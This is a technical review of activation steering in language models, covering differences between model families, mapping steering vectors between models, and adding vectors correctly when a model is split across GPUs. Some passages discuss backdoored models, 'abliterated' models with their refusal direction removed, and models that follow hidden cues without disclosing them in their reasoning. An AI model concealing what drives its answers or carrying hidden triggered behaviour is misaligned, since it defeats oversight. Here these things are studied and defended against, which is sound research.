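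The clearest difference between families concerns extrinsic hallucination, meaning claims that neither the prompt nor the training data supports. CAA and PCA improved accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B by 50% relative to the baseline, but no method had much effect on Gemma or Qwen. The test may at least partly explain the gap between Llama and Qwen. The researchers used a question set made with Llama-3.1-70B and had Llama models judge the answers, which may suit a smaller Llama model better than a Qwen model. Size can't explain the gap, since the Llama model has 8 billion parameters and the Qwen model has 7 billion.

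Side effects also varied between families. Steering towards compliance with harmful requests made Llama's scores on explicit bias and everyday morality much worse, but hardly affected Qwen's. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Anyone applying a method to a new family therefore has to check its side effects again.

Raj's results are more encouraging. Raj calibrated steering strength with a limit of 3 points of lost accuracy, and found a usable strength for difference-of-means vectors in nearly every case. But most of that evidence is modest changes in answer probabilities rather than changes in free text.

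### A vector that moved Gemma but not Qwen

A more recent experiment seems at first to show a clear difference between families. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026, a different team from TopoSteer's) gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. Models often follow such cues without mentioning them in their written reasoning, and the steering vector was meant to make them mention the cue.

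It worked on Gemma-3 12B. The share of answers that acknowledged the professor's remark rose by 26 percentage points on MMLU and by 10 points on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose by an average of 7 points across four kinds of cue. The model followed cues about as often as before. Among the MMLU answers that followed the cue, the share that failed to mention it fell from 31% to 5%. So the vector seems to have changed what the model disclosed without making the cue more influential.

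On Qwen-3.5 9B, the effect was close to zero on MMLU and BBH. On GPQA, acknowledgement rose by 5 and 6 points for two cues and fell by 2 and 4 points for the other two.

Model family alone doesn't explain these results, because Gemma-3 4B didn't respond either, although it belongs to the same family as the model that did. Of the study's three models, only the largest responded, so size fits the results at least as well as family does. Qwen3.5's linear-attention layers are another possible cause, but they can't be enough to prevent steering on their own, because Herbster and colleagues steered Qwen3.6-27B, which probably has the same layout.

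The steering was also tuned too poorly to support a conclusion about families. Nguyen and colleagues used the same three strengths, 2.5, 5 and 7.5, for every model, without scaling them to the magnitude of the activations. Qwen's pooled effect on GPQA became distinguishable from zero only at 7.5, where it was about 4 points, so stronger steering might have had a larger effect. They chose each layer by how well a linear probe could detect acknowledgement there, and the chosen layers varied widely between cues. For the four GPQA cues, they were 9, 24, 25 and 4 in Qwen, and 15, 12, 7 and 41 in Gemma-3 12B. The researchers themselves call this criterion weak, and the probes' accuracy was unrelated to the effect of steering.

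The method used to build the vector made little difference. On MMLU, four methods raised acknowledgement in Gemma-3 12B by 24 to 28 points: a difference of means from real answers, one from templates, and two kinds of training by gradient descent. The vector's effect depended mostly on the test questions. Across datasets, it correlated at 0.97 with how steerable those questions were, and at only 0.22 with how steerable the questions used to build the vector were. Shared noise inflates the first figure, but measuring the two quantities on separate halves of the data still gave a correlation of about 0.75.

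### Backdoors, and damage that multiple choice can miss

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They were concerned about "abliterated" models, open-weight models from which someone has removed the refusal direction. Hugging Face hosts more than 9,000 models with that word in their names, mostly from individual uploaders, and users can't easily tell whether one also contains a backdoor.

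They took a direction from six questions that Anthropic had used to build probes for detecting backdoored models. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction borrowed from detection work may not work for steering, because a probe can read a property at a layer where steering has no effect, as Billa also found. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, so the backdoors weren't immune to steering, but a user worried about an unknown backdoor doesn't have the trigger.

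Harabor and colleagues also found no single steering setting that disabled the backdoor across a whole family without breaking the models. A setting that works on one model may therefore have no effect on another in the same family, or may break it.

They add that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers, which fits the losses Raj found on written maths problems. A multiple-choice test usually needs only one correct token, or just compares the probabilities of fixed answers, so a model can pass even if it can't finish a sentence.

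### Are larger models easier to steer?

In contrast to these failures, Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) report that newer and larger models were more steerable across hundreds of concepts. Their paper, *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, appeared in Science and is a revised version of *Aggregate and conquer*. In the earlier version, they say they varied steering strength by concept and by model, so a badly scaled vector is less likely to explain the differences between models here than in the faithfulness study.

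Some other evidence also links steering success to model size. In Da Silva and colleagues' tests, task vectors worked reasonably well on all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters, but results for smaller models were erratic. Gemma-3 12B responded to the faithfulness vector, but Gemma-3 4B didn't. Herbster and colleagues got strong results on models with 27 and 70 billion parameters.

The trend doesn't extend to every method. Da Silva and colleagues include Llama 3.1 70B Instruct among their examples of function vectors working unreliably, and DoLa lowered Qwen2 72B's performance on TruthfulQA more than Qwen2 7B's. Larger models may also counteract some steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and Servaes (2026) describe Llama-3.3-70B correcting itself after an SAE feature had pushed it off topic, for example towards body positions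 in the middle of a maths question. They didn't test steering towards harmful content, so it isn't known whether the model would correct itself in that case.

"Newer and larger" also combines two properties that tend to go together. A recent 70-billion-parameter model differs from an older 7-billion one in training data, post-training and general competence as well as size. General competence could affect the measurement a lot. If a judge has to recognise a concept in a readable answer, a model that still writes well while being steered will score higher, even if the vector doesn't move its internal state any further.

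A small model can look unsteerable because of how the researcher extracted the vector. Davarmanesh and colleagues got much higher success rates from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama only by recording activations at better-chosen tokens. A size trend measured with one fixed extraction method could therefore partly reflect which models the method suits. The claim that large models are easier to steer with a vector is plausible, but it would be more convincing if it held within one generation of one family, with the extraction method tuned for each size.

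### What might explain the differences

The best-supported explanation for failures at default settings is a mismatch in scale between the steering vector and the activation it is added to. A function vector made from a few heads can be much smaller than the activation, and Da Silva and colleagues found that changing the vector's strength made steering work on many models where it had failed. Their search also varied the number of heads, so scale alone explains at most the two in five failures that the search fixed, and it can't explain the models that failed at every strength.

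They also compared the models' numbers of layers, attention heads and key-value heads, hidden size, vocabulary, type of attention, activation function and context length, but none of these separated the models that worked from those that didn't. For example, task vectors worked in GPT-J 6B but were unreliable in Pythia 6.9B, although the same group made both models, at nearly the same size and with the same parallel blocks.

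Norm placement isn't among the features they name. In theory it should matter for function vectors, because a function vector sums the heads' raw outputs and so leaves out the output norms in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. But function vectors followed similar trends in those two families and in the others, so norm placement is unlikely to be the main cause.

Gemma 2 9B was the one architectural oddity. The logit lens already gave its top token a probability of nearly 1 in early layers. Google trained the model by distillation, meaning it learned to imitate a larger model's predictions. It is unclear whether distillation causes this pattern, since Gemma 2 differs from the other models in several ways.

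Differences in training may also explain why a method works on one family and not another, but there is little direct evidence for this. Many recent models go through a second stage of pretraining on better text, with a lower learning rate. Da Silva and colleagues suspected that this stage produces the late jump in probabilities that stops DoLa from working. They checked saved versions of OLMo and found no significant difference between the end of the first stage and the end of the second. The late jump had appeared by 100 billion tokens, very early in training. This makes the second stage an unlikely cause in OLMo, but the result may not hold for other models. They also speculate that the quantity, quality and style of the training data matter, but they didn't test this. The contrast between GPT-J and Pythia suggests that data isn't the only factor, because EleutherAI trained both on the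 same collection of text, the Pile.

The evidence on post-training is better controlled, because a base model and its chat version share an architecture and nearly all of their training. Function vectors worked better on average in the post-trained versions, especially where the base model had done poorly, and the advantage was largest for vectors that included many heads. Task vectors, however, worked worse in post-trained models. So whether post-training makes a model easier or harder to steer depends on the method, and a vector method tested on a base model should be tested again on the chat version before anyone relies on it there.

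Differences in evaluation probably explain more of the disagreement between papers than is usually acknowledged. In the same model, the faithfulness vector gained 26 points on one dataset and 7 on another, a gap as large as many reported differences between families. DoLa improved Pythia's results on one factuality test and worsened them on another. Multiple-choice tests can miss damage, and a judge model may give higher scores to answers from its own family. When two papers disagree about whether a method works on Llama and Qwen, they have often used different questions, metrics and amounts of tuning, any of which could produce the disagreement even if the model family had no effect.

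## Can a steering vector be moved from one model to another?

A steering vector can often be moved from one model to another, but how much of its effect remains depends on how closely the two models are related. A user can copy the vector unchanged between a base model and its fine-tuned versions. For other pairs of models, the user must first map it from one model's residual stream to the other's. In the best-measured transfers between model families, the mapped vector had 30% to 93% of the effect of the target model's own vector.

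### Copying a vector between versions of one model

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and usually changes them only slightly. The versions therefore share a hidden size and depth, and probably many directions too. Sinii and colleagues tested how far this goes with the maths vectors they had trained by reinforcement learning, one for every layer. They moved the whole set from one version, the donor, to another, the recipient, and measured

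normalised gain = (score with the donor's vectors − score with none) / (score with the recipient's own vectors − score with none)

A gain of 1 means the donor's vectors worked as well as the recipient's own, and a negative gain means they did harm.

| Recipient | Base as donor | Instruct as donor | Math as donor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B base | – | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B Instruct | 0.94 | – | 0.31 |
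| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.36 | 0.21 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | – | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 0.55 | – | −0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.32 | 0.05 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | – | 0.28 | No such model |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.74 | – | No such model |

The median score across the 14 swaps is 0.34. Vectors transferred better from base to Instruct (0.55 to 0.94) than from Instruct to base (0.28 to 0.38), though the measure may exaggerate this difference. If a base model's own vectors add 20 points and an Instruct model's add 5, a transferred vector that adds 5 points scores 0.25 on the base model and 1 on the Instruct model.

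Transfer failed most clearly between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-7B Instruct. The Math vectors made the Instruct model worse, and the Instruct vectors did almost nothing for the Math model. Yet the Math vectors worked well in the 7B base model, so two specialised versions may differ more from each other than either does from the base. The researchers appear to have copied the vectors at their original strength, and a lower strength might have avoided the harm.

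These vectors are also an imperfect guide to how well an honesty or refusal vector would transfer between models. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a full set of them raised average accuracy on six maths benchmarks from 11.7% to 25.8% when the model sampled its answers at random. Without any vectors, the model reached 21.5% when it always picked the most likely token. Much of the benefit may therefore come from making the output less random, and that effect could transfer more easily than a concept.

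### Why a raw vector fails in an unrelated model

Models often have different hidden sizes, such as 2,304 for Gemma 2 2B and 3,584 for Gemma 2 9B. Even when two models have the same hidden size, their axes do not match, because each model's training starts from its own random weights.

The concepts may still be arranged similarly relative to each other. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) computed the cosine similarity between every pair of vectors for 20,000 tokens in each model. These similarities mostly correlated strongly between different sizes of GPT-2 and between different sizes of Llama 3, but the correlation was low for Gemma 2. For the larger Llama models, which have separate embedding and unembedding matrices, only the unembeddings matched.

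A high correlation is a good reason to look for a linear map, but it doesn't mean that a raw vector would work, because rotating all the vectors together leaves their cosine similarities unchanged.

### Ways to build a map

Emb2Emb, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, uses only the models' unembedding matrices:

1. Choose two models with the same tokenizer and sample 100,000 tokens.
2. Take each token's unembedding vector from both models.
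3. Use least squares to find the matrix E that best turns the source's vectors into the target's.
4. Add αEv to the target's residual stream, where v is the source's steering vector.

The idea is that a steering vector pushes the output towards certain tokens, and E finds the direction that favours the same tokens in the target model. This reasoning is most convincing near the last layer. At earlier layers, it depends on the residual stream carrying the added vector forward.

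An affine map uses activations instead. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that models with the same tokenizer and similar training data have approximately linearly related activations. The map is fitted as follows:

1. Choose a layer in each model, at a similar relative depth.
2. Run the same text through both models and record the activations h_A and h_B.
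3. Find the matrix M and the offset b that make Mh_A + b as close as possible to h_B.
4. Apply the map to the steering vector.

With a shared tokenizer, every token gives a matching pair of activations. Between families, the tokens differ. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, get around this by recording only the last token of each text. They cut the texts at word boundaries, so that this token belongs to the same word in both models. They also use ridge regression, which penalises large entries in M:

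```python
A = HA - HA.mean(0)          # texts × d_A, source activations
B = HB - HB.mean(0)          # texts × d_B, target activations
I = torch.eye(A.shape[1])
M = torch.linalg.solve(A.T @ A + ridge * I, A.T @ B).T    # d_B × d_A
v_B = M @ v_A
```

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It computes one set of features from both activations, and each feature i has a direction in each model:

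f = ReLU(W_A h_A + W_B h_B + c)

h_A ≈ c_A + Σ fᵢaᵢ

h_B ≈ c_B + Σ fᵢbᵢ

To move a vector, the user writes it as a weighted sum of the directions aᵢ and replaces each aᵢ with bᵢ. A feature that only one model uses has almost no direction in the other, so it cannot be moved. Bello and colleagues mention crosscoders mainly as a tool for comparing base and instruction-tuned models. They tested a simpler, related method, which maps the feature activations of an ordinary SAE for Gemma 2 2B to the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B. This method steered better than mapping the residual-stream vector for writing in capitals, mentioning dogs and writing in French.

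Their other evidence for shared features is weak. They fitted a linear map between the feature directions of separate SAEs for the two models, and the remaining error had a norm of about 114. If every feature direction has length 1, as is usual, the 16,384 directions being predicted have a combined norm of 128, and even a fit on 3,584 unrelated columns would leave an error of about 113. The fit is therefore no better than chance, perhaps because separately trained SAEs list their features in different orders.

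A map can also connect many layers. Bello and colleagues suggest predicting one target layer from all the source layers, since no single source layer may contain the same features:

h_B at layer ℓ ≈ b + Σⱼ Mⱼ (h_A at layer j)

The moved vector is then Σⱼ Mⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is the difference of means at source layer j. Repeating this for every target layer gives a many-to-many map. For two models that each have 32 layers and a hidden size of 4,096, this map would have 1,024 matrices with about 17 billion entries in total, which is probably more than the number of parameters in either model.

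The choice of layers matters even within one model. When Sinii and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-Math-7B at an early layer, the resulting change in activations at later layers soon became almost perpendicular to the steering vectors trained at those layers. A map fitted between two layers therefore does not reliably predict how vectors move between other layers.

### An example with two numbers

Suppose both models have a hidden size of 2, and an activation (x, y) in model A corresponds to (10 − y, 2x) in model B. The offset is b = (10, 0), and M turns (x, y) into (−y, 2x).

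In model A, the positive examples have a mean activation of (3, 2) and the negative ones (1, 1), so v = (2, 1). In model B, the same examples have means of (8, 6) and (9, 2), which gives a steering vector of (−1, 4). The table compares ways of deriving this vector from v.

| Vector used in model B | Value | Angle to the correct vector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw v | (2, 1) | 77° |
| Mv | (−1, 4) | 0° |
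| Mv + b | (9, 4) | 80° |
| M(2v) + b | (8, 8) | 59° |

The raw vector is nearly perpendicular to the correct one, although the two models have the same width. Leaving out the offset gives exactly the correct vector, and including it makes the result badly wrong.

### With or without the offset?

Bello and colleagues define the moved vector as Mv + b, while Sadeghi and Becker use Mv alone. The second version is correct for a vector that the user adds to an activation. If steering moves model A from h to h + v, the mapped state moves by

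(M(h + v) + b) − (Mh + b) = Mv

The offset appears in both states and cancels. Adding it anyway makes no sense for a steering vector, because doubling v would then change the direction of the result as well as its length, as the last row of the table shows, and a zero vector would become a nonzero edit.

The harm from the offset depends on its size. Bello and colleagues report successful transfers with their formula, so the offset may have been small compared with Mv in their models, but they do not compare the two versions in their main experiments. The offset could be much larger in other models. Sadeghi and Becker found that activations in Gemma 3 12B had a length of about 40,000 at the layer they steered, compared with about 10 in Llama 3.1 8B and 40 in Qwen3.5 9B.

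Task vectors are an exception. They overwrite an activation instead of shifting it, so they represent a state, and a state needs the offset.

### Probes and steering vectors need different rules

A probe direction w turns an activation into a score, w·h. To use it in model B, the user needs a direction that gives the same scores to model B's activations. Sadeghi and Becker fit a second map, from B to A, with matrix R and offset r, and substitute it into the score:

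w·h_A ≈ w·(Rh_B + r) = (Rᵀw)·h_B + a constant

The probe is therefore multiplied by Rᵀ, the transpose of the reverse map, while a steering vector is multiplied by M. In the example above, the probe w = (1, 1) becomes (−1, 0.5) in model B. Multiplying it by M would instead give (−1, 2), a probe that gives different scores to some texts that the original probe scores the same.

The two rules give the same direction if M only rotates activations and scales them all equally. Real maps can be far from this, as Sadeghi and Becker found when they deliberately applied the wrong rule. The forward rule steered better in all 12 combinations of model pair and concept. The difference was sometimes small between Llama and Qwen, so someone who tested only that pair could easily miss the mistake. But Gemma's truthfulness vector kept 62% of the effect in Llama with the forward rule and had a slightly reversed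 effect with the probe rule. Probes moved to Gemma kept 86–91% of their above-chance performance with the probe rule and at most 17% with the forward rule.

This is a problem for Emb2Emb, which fits a map between unembedding vectors and applies it to a steering vector. An unembedding vector is a kind of probe, because the model multiplies it by the final activation to get a token's score, so the map follows the probe rule. In the example, Emb2Emb would give (−1, 1), which is 31° from the correct vector. The method should work best when the two models' token vectors differ mainly by a rotation. Lee and colleagues' similarity measure tests for roughly that condition, so it is worth checking before using Emb2Emb.

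### Moves within a family

Lee and colleagues moved vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to the 8-billion-parameter model. On two-choice questions, they measured how the probability of the target answer changed with steering strength. In most cases, it followed the same trend with the moved vectors as with the larger model's own. In GPT-2, they subtracted toxicity vectors while the model continued 1,199 prompts known to produce toxic text. The moved vectors mostly worked about as well as the original ones.

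The mapped vectors also seemed to keep some of their meaning. When a vector for myopia, the preference for immediate rewards, was mapped from the 8B model to the 3B model, its nearest tokens included "straightforward", "simpler" and "immediate". "Straightforward" was also among the nearest tokens to the 3B model's own myopia vector.

The unembeddings of Llama 3's 11-billion-parameter vision model also matched those of the text models. This makes it plausible that steering vectors could transfer from text-only to vision-language models, but it doesn't show that they do.

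Bello and colleagues used an affine map to move refusal vectors between Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and report that the moved vectors had the same effect as vectors built in the target model. GPT-4.1 judged whether answers to harmful requests were harmless, but it judged only 15 answers at each steering strength. The result is still interesting because Gemma 2 is the family where Lee and colleagues found low similarity between token vectors. A map fitted on activations may therefore work even where the geometry of the unembeddings gives little reason to expect it to.

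Bello and colleagues' multiple-choice results are harder to interpret. For each task, they compared the 9B model's preference for the target answer when steered with its own vector and with one moved from the 2B model, and found a high correlation across questions. But some questions favour the target answer far more than others even without steering, so the correlation would be high even if neither vector had any effect. It is therefore weak evidence of transfer unless the vectors clearly changed the answers. Bello and colleagues also cite a concurrent study by Oozeer and colleagues, which had mixed or negative results with affine maps and relied mainly on a nonlinear one.

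### Moves between families

Sadeghi and Becker give the most detailed numbers for moving vectors between model families. They fitted maps between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B on 12,800 Wikipedia texts that were not chosen for the concepts being moved. They then used these maps to move difference-of-means vectors for truthfulness, sentiment and "unknown", which makes a model more likely to say that it doesn't know.

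They compared each moved vector with the target model's own vector when both had the same side effect, measured as the change in next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences. The table gives the share of the steering effect that remained after the move. The last column gives the share of above-chance performance that probes kept, as a range across the three concepts.

| Move | Truthfulness | Sentiment | "Unknown" | Probes |
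| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama to Qwen | 64% | 93% | 40% | 81–92% |
| Llama to Gemma | 44% | 72% | 57% | 86–92% |
| Qwen to Llama | 54% | 65% | 30% | 83–91% |
| Qwen to Gemma | 53% | 70% | 40% | 88–91% |
| Gemma to Llama | 62% | 70% | 32% | 91–95% |
| Gemma to Qwen | 69% | 81% | 79% | 89–96% |

Every vector kept some of its effect when moved to another model, and the sentiment vector usually kept the most. For truthfulness and sentiment, the effect is a change in the relative probability of answers or words, which may not change what the model writes. For "unknown", the effect is how much more often the model abstains on questions it had answered wrongly and inconsistently.

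The "unknown" percentages overstate how well transfer works, because almost any intervention can change inconsistent answers. The vector moved from Llama to Qwen raised abstention by 12 points, but a random direction with the same side effect raised it by 9. Qwen's own vector raised it by 30. The vector moved from Gemma to Qwen raised it by 24 points, which is stronger evidence of transfer.

Sadeghi and Becker conclude that probes tend to transfer between models better than steering vectors do. This held in 11 of the 12 comparisons for truthfulness and sentiment, but the percentages for probes and steering vectors measure different things, and the probe measure has a ceiling that hides losses. On a scale without that ceiling, probes transferred better in nine of the 12. The comparisons are also not independent, because they all involve the same three models.

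The map itself may cause part of the loss. It explained 48–70% of the variation in the target model's activations on held-out neutral text, but only 13–47% on the texts used for truthfulness and sentiment. However, maps with a better fit did not transfer steering better. For truthfulness, the map from Llama to Gemma had the best fit and the worst transfer, while the map from Gemma to Qwen had the worst fit and the best transfer. The overall fit covers every direction in the activation, while steering depends on only a few.

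Similarity to the target model's own vector is an equally poor test of whether a moved vector will work. The sentiment vectors moved to Gemma had cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own vector, yet kept 72% and 70% of its effect. Most of the length of Gemma's vector seems to lie in directions unrelated to sentiment. A moved vector with low similarity may still work, so the only reliable check is to steer the target model with it.

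### The strength still has to be set

Mapping a steering vector to another model does not preserve its strength. Lee and colleagues multiplied their GPT-2 vectors by 20 in the small, medium and large models but by 4 in GPT-2-XL. Ridge regression also tends to shrink the vectors it maps, so their length after mapping is a poor guide to how strongly to apply them.

Scaling the vector to the target model's activations helps, but the suitable strength can still differ between models. Sadeghi and Becker rescaled every moved vector to length 1 and multiplied it by a fraction of the activation's length. Their reference strength was 10% of that length in Llama and Qwen. In Gemma, 10% caused a side effect about 100 times as large, so they used 1%. A moved vector therefore needs the same calibration as a new one, including a test of both signs.

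### What a move costs

A fresh difference of means is usually cheaper than a map. The following table leaves out calibration, which every option needs.

| Approach | Text to run | Other work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying within one model's versions | None | None |
| Emb2Emb | None | Least squares on 100,000 token vectors |
| Affine map (Bello and colleagues) | 10 million tokens through both models | Training the map |
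| Affine map (Sadeghi and Becker) | 16,000 short texts through both models | Ridge regression on a CPU |
| Fresh refusal vector (Bello and colleagues) | 256 prompts through the target | Subtracting two means |
| Fresh sentiment vector (Sadeghi and Becker) | 1,000 reviews through the target | Subtracting two means |

The 16,000 texts include 3,200 that Sadeghi and Becker held out to choose the ridge penalty. A map can transfer many vectors, but theirs would have to replace about 16 sentiment vectors computed directly in the target model before it reduced the number of texts run through that model. If the 256 refusal prompts average 50 tokens each, Bello and colleagues' map would have to replace nearly 800 refusal vectors before it reduced the number of tokens.

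The need for calibration further weakens the case for a map, because choosing a strength requires examples of the behaviour in the target model, and anyone who has those can usually build a new vector from them. Bello and colleagues searched for working layers in both models before they fitted the map for refusal. Moving a vector makes more sense when someone has published it without the examples behind it, or when it took a lot of compute to train. Sinii and colleagues generated 2,048 answers for every training step, so trying an existing vector on a related model first takes very little compute by comparison.

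## Where must the vector be added when a model is split across GPUs?

When several GPUs share a model, the user has to add the steering vector exactly once to every copy of the residual stream. An ordinary hook on a block's output usually does this if it runs in every process that holds the block. Most errors come from adding the vector before the GPUs combine their partial results, or from adding it on too few GPUs.

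### Why one GPU is often not enough

A model's weights need memory equal to the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. Most open-weight models use 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, so 70 billion parameters take 140 GB. NVIDIA's A100, a common research GPU, has at most 80 GB.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | 16-bit weights | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
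| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 46.7 | 93 GB | 47 GB | 23 GB |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 | 568 GB | 284 GB | 142 GB |

A mixture-of-experts model such as Mixtral needs all its experts in memory, because any of them may be needed next.

The KV cache needs memory in addition to the weights. Llama 3.1 70B stores keys and values for 8 heads of 128 numbers in each of its 80 blocks, or about 0.33 MB per token, so ten conversations of 8,000 tokens each need another 26 GB. Recording activations also takes memory. Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026) calculate in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* that saving one activation per block for 1,500 tokens of this model takes about 2 GB. They ran the model on four 48 GB GPUs, which leaves about 13 GB per GPU after an even split of the weights.

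Four-bit weights would fit on one GPU, but the lower precision may reduce accuracy. It also changes the activations slightly, so it is safest to record the vector on the version of the model that will be steered.

### Five ways to split a model

The simplest way to split a model is with a device map, which places whole blocks on different GPUs controlled by a single process. In an example from Hugging Face's *Handling big models*, GPT-J has blocks 0–23 on GPU 0 and blocks 24–27 on GPU 1. The library moves the activations between GPUs, so steering code written for one GPU needs little change. But only one GPU works at a time, so this method is slow.

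The other four methods normally run one process per GPU, called a rank. Pipeline parallelism also divides the model into consecutive groups of blocks, called stages, but the stages can work on different requests at the same time. Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each block, so all the ranks work on the same token together. This requires frequent communication. vLLM's *Parallelism and Scaling* recommends using it within a machine and pipeline parallelism between machines. Expert parallelism puts whole experts on different GPUs. Data parallelism gives each rank, or group of ranks, a copy of the model and its own share of the requests.

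| Method | What each GPU holds | Where to edit the output of block ℓ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Device map | Some whole blocks | On the GPU with block ℓ |
| Pipeline parallelism | One stage of consecutive blocks | On the stage with block ℓ |
| Tensor parallelism | A part of every large matrix | On every rank |
| Expert parallelism | Some whole experts | On every rank that holds the token's residual stream |
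| Data parallelism | A copy of the model | On the rank that handles the request |

Large deployments combine these methods. For 16 GPUs in two machines, vLLM's documentation suggests two pipeline stages of eight tensor-parallel ranks each. To steer block 35 of an 80-block model, all eight ranks of the first stage, and no others, must add the vector.

### Inside a tensor-parallel block

Most software follows the scheme that Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019), in *Megatron-LM*, introduced for training. An MLP first expands its input x to a larger number of units, applies an activation function to each unit, and then reduces the result to d numbers:

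MLP(x) = W_down · act(W_up x)

With four ranks, each rank takes a quarter of the units and the parts of both matrices that belong to them. Rank i computes

yᵢ = W_down,ᵢ · act(W_up,ᵢ x)

and the full result is y = y₀ + y₁ + y₂ + y₃. This works because the activation function treats each unit separately. If each rank held only part of the input to every unit, the ranks would have to add up their results before applying the function.

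Attention works similarly. Each rank computes a quarter of the heads and multiplies their outputs by its part of the output matrix, which again gives a partial output of d numbers.

An all-reduce then sums the four partial outputs and gives every rank the total. Each block needs two all-reduces, one after attention and one after the MLP. Each rank adds the total to its own copy of the residual stream. Since all the copies start from the same embedding and receive the same totals, they stay identical throughout the network. The ranks also duplicate the norms instead of splitting them.

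A partial output has the same shape as a complete one, so PyTorch raises no error if a hook edits the wrong one.

### Two mistakes with four ranks

Suppose the residual stream is (1, 1) on all four ranks, and their partial MLP outputs are (1, 0), (0, 2), (−1, 1) and (2, −1). These outputs sum to (2, 2), so the stream becomes (3, 3). The user wants to add αv = (1, 0).

| Where the code adds αv | Stream on rank 0 | Stream on ranks 1–3 |
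| --- | --- | --- |
| Nowhere | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |
| To every partial output, before the sum | (7, 3) | (7, 3) |
| After the sum, on rank 0 only | (4, 3) | (3, 3) |
| After the sum, on every rank | (4, 3) | (4, 3) |

Adding the vector before the sum makes the edit four times too large:

(y₀ + αv) + (y₁ + αv) + (y₂ + αv) + (y₃ + αv) = y + 4αv

The model may still respond well if α happens to be small. But the same code on eight GPUs would add 8αv, so a calibrated strength would stop working when the number of GPUs changed.

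Other steering rules behave differently when applied to the partial outputs. Removing a direction u from every partial output also removes it from their sum, because the projections of the parts onto u add up to the projection of the sum. Setting the projection of each of four partial outputs to a target t gives a total projection of 4t. Rules with a threshold, such as mirror steering, fail because they compare only part of the output with a threshold meant for all of it.

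Adding the vector only on rank 0 makes that rank's copy of the residual stream differ from the others by αv. In the next block, the heads on rank 0 read the steered stream, while the other heads read the unsteered one. Each later all-reduce sums only the attention or MLP outputs, not the stream itself, so the copies still differ by αv after the last block.

At the output, each rank usually scores a different part of the vocabulary. If only rank 0 added the vector, it would score its quarter of the tokens from a steered stream, while the other ranks would score theirs from unsteered streams. A vector for Paris would lose its direct effect on the word "Paris" if another rank scored that word. This failure could easily look like a weak vector or a badly chosen layer.

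This mistake is easy to make because distributed programs often put printing and saving inside a block such as `if rank == 0:`, and the hook can end up there too. Random control vectors can cause the same problem if each rank draws its own. Generating the vector once and giving every rank the same copy prevents this.

Fixed addition must add αv after the all-reduce, once on every tensor-parallel rank. A hook on the block's output is normally in the right place because it receives the complete stream. Cooney's *vLLM-lens*, a plugin for vLLM, steers on every tensor-parallel rank but records activations on only one, since the copies are identical.

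Hooks on attention or the MLP need more care because some software performs the all-reduce inside the module and some does it afterwards. In models with parallel blocks, such as GPT-J, one all-reduce can cover both attention and the MLP, so a hook on either may capture only a partial output. Comparing the output on two ranks shows whether it is complete, because complete outputs match and partial ones almost never do.

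### Is the residual stream sharded?

In standard tensor parallelism, each GPU holds the full residual stream but only some of the attention heads and MLP units. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022) state in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* that the inputs to attention and the MLP are not split. Desai and colleagues' system is consistent with this, since it records all d numbers for a token under tensor parallelism. They write that tensor parallelism leaves hidden states "sharded across devices" and makes intervention infeasible without extra work, but in the standard scheme the hidden states are sharded only inside attention and the MLP.

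The paper's experiments show that steering can work on a split model. At layer 35 of Llama 3.1 70B, the preference for the target answer rose by about 0.7 for each unit of α. Other results are less reliable. The paper lists results for layers 35 and 62 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has only 32 layers, and a caption in the throughput results still contains a note to replace dummy values.

Korthikanti and colleagues also introduced sequence parallelism, a variant that splits the residual stream across ranks. With tensor parallelism alone, every rank repeats the same norms on the same tokens, which wastes memory. Sequence parallelism instead gives each rank a share of the tokens where the norms are computed. With eight tokens and four ranks, rank 0 holds tokens 0 and 1, rank 1 holds tokens 2 and 3, and so on. Each rank holds all d numbers for each of its tokens.

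Sequence parallelism replaces the all-reduce with two steps. A reduce-scatter adds up the partial outputs but gives each rank only the totals for its own tokens. After the norm, an all-gather gives every rank all the tokens again for attention or the MLP.

For a constant vector, the hook doesn't need to change. Each rank adds αv to its own tokens after the reduce-scatter, so every token receives it once. If only rank 0 adds it, only that rank's quarter of the tokens receives the vector.

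Edits at particular positions do need to change. A hook that skips position 0 to protect the first token would skip tokens 0, 2, 4 and 6 in the example, because each rank counts from zero. Many methods record the last token, which is only on the last rank. An edit with a separate vector for every token must be divided among the ranks, or its shape will be wrong. vLLM's *Sequence Parallelism* describes this problem for image features that the model adds to the stream.

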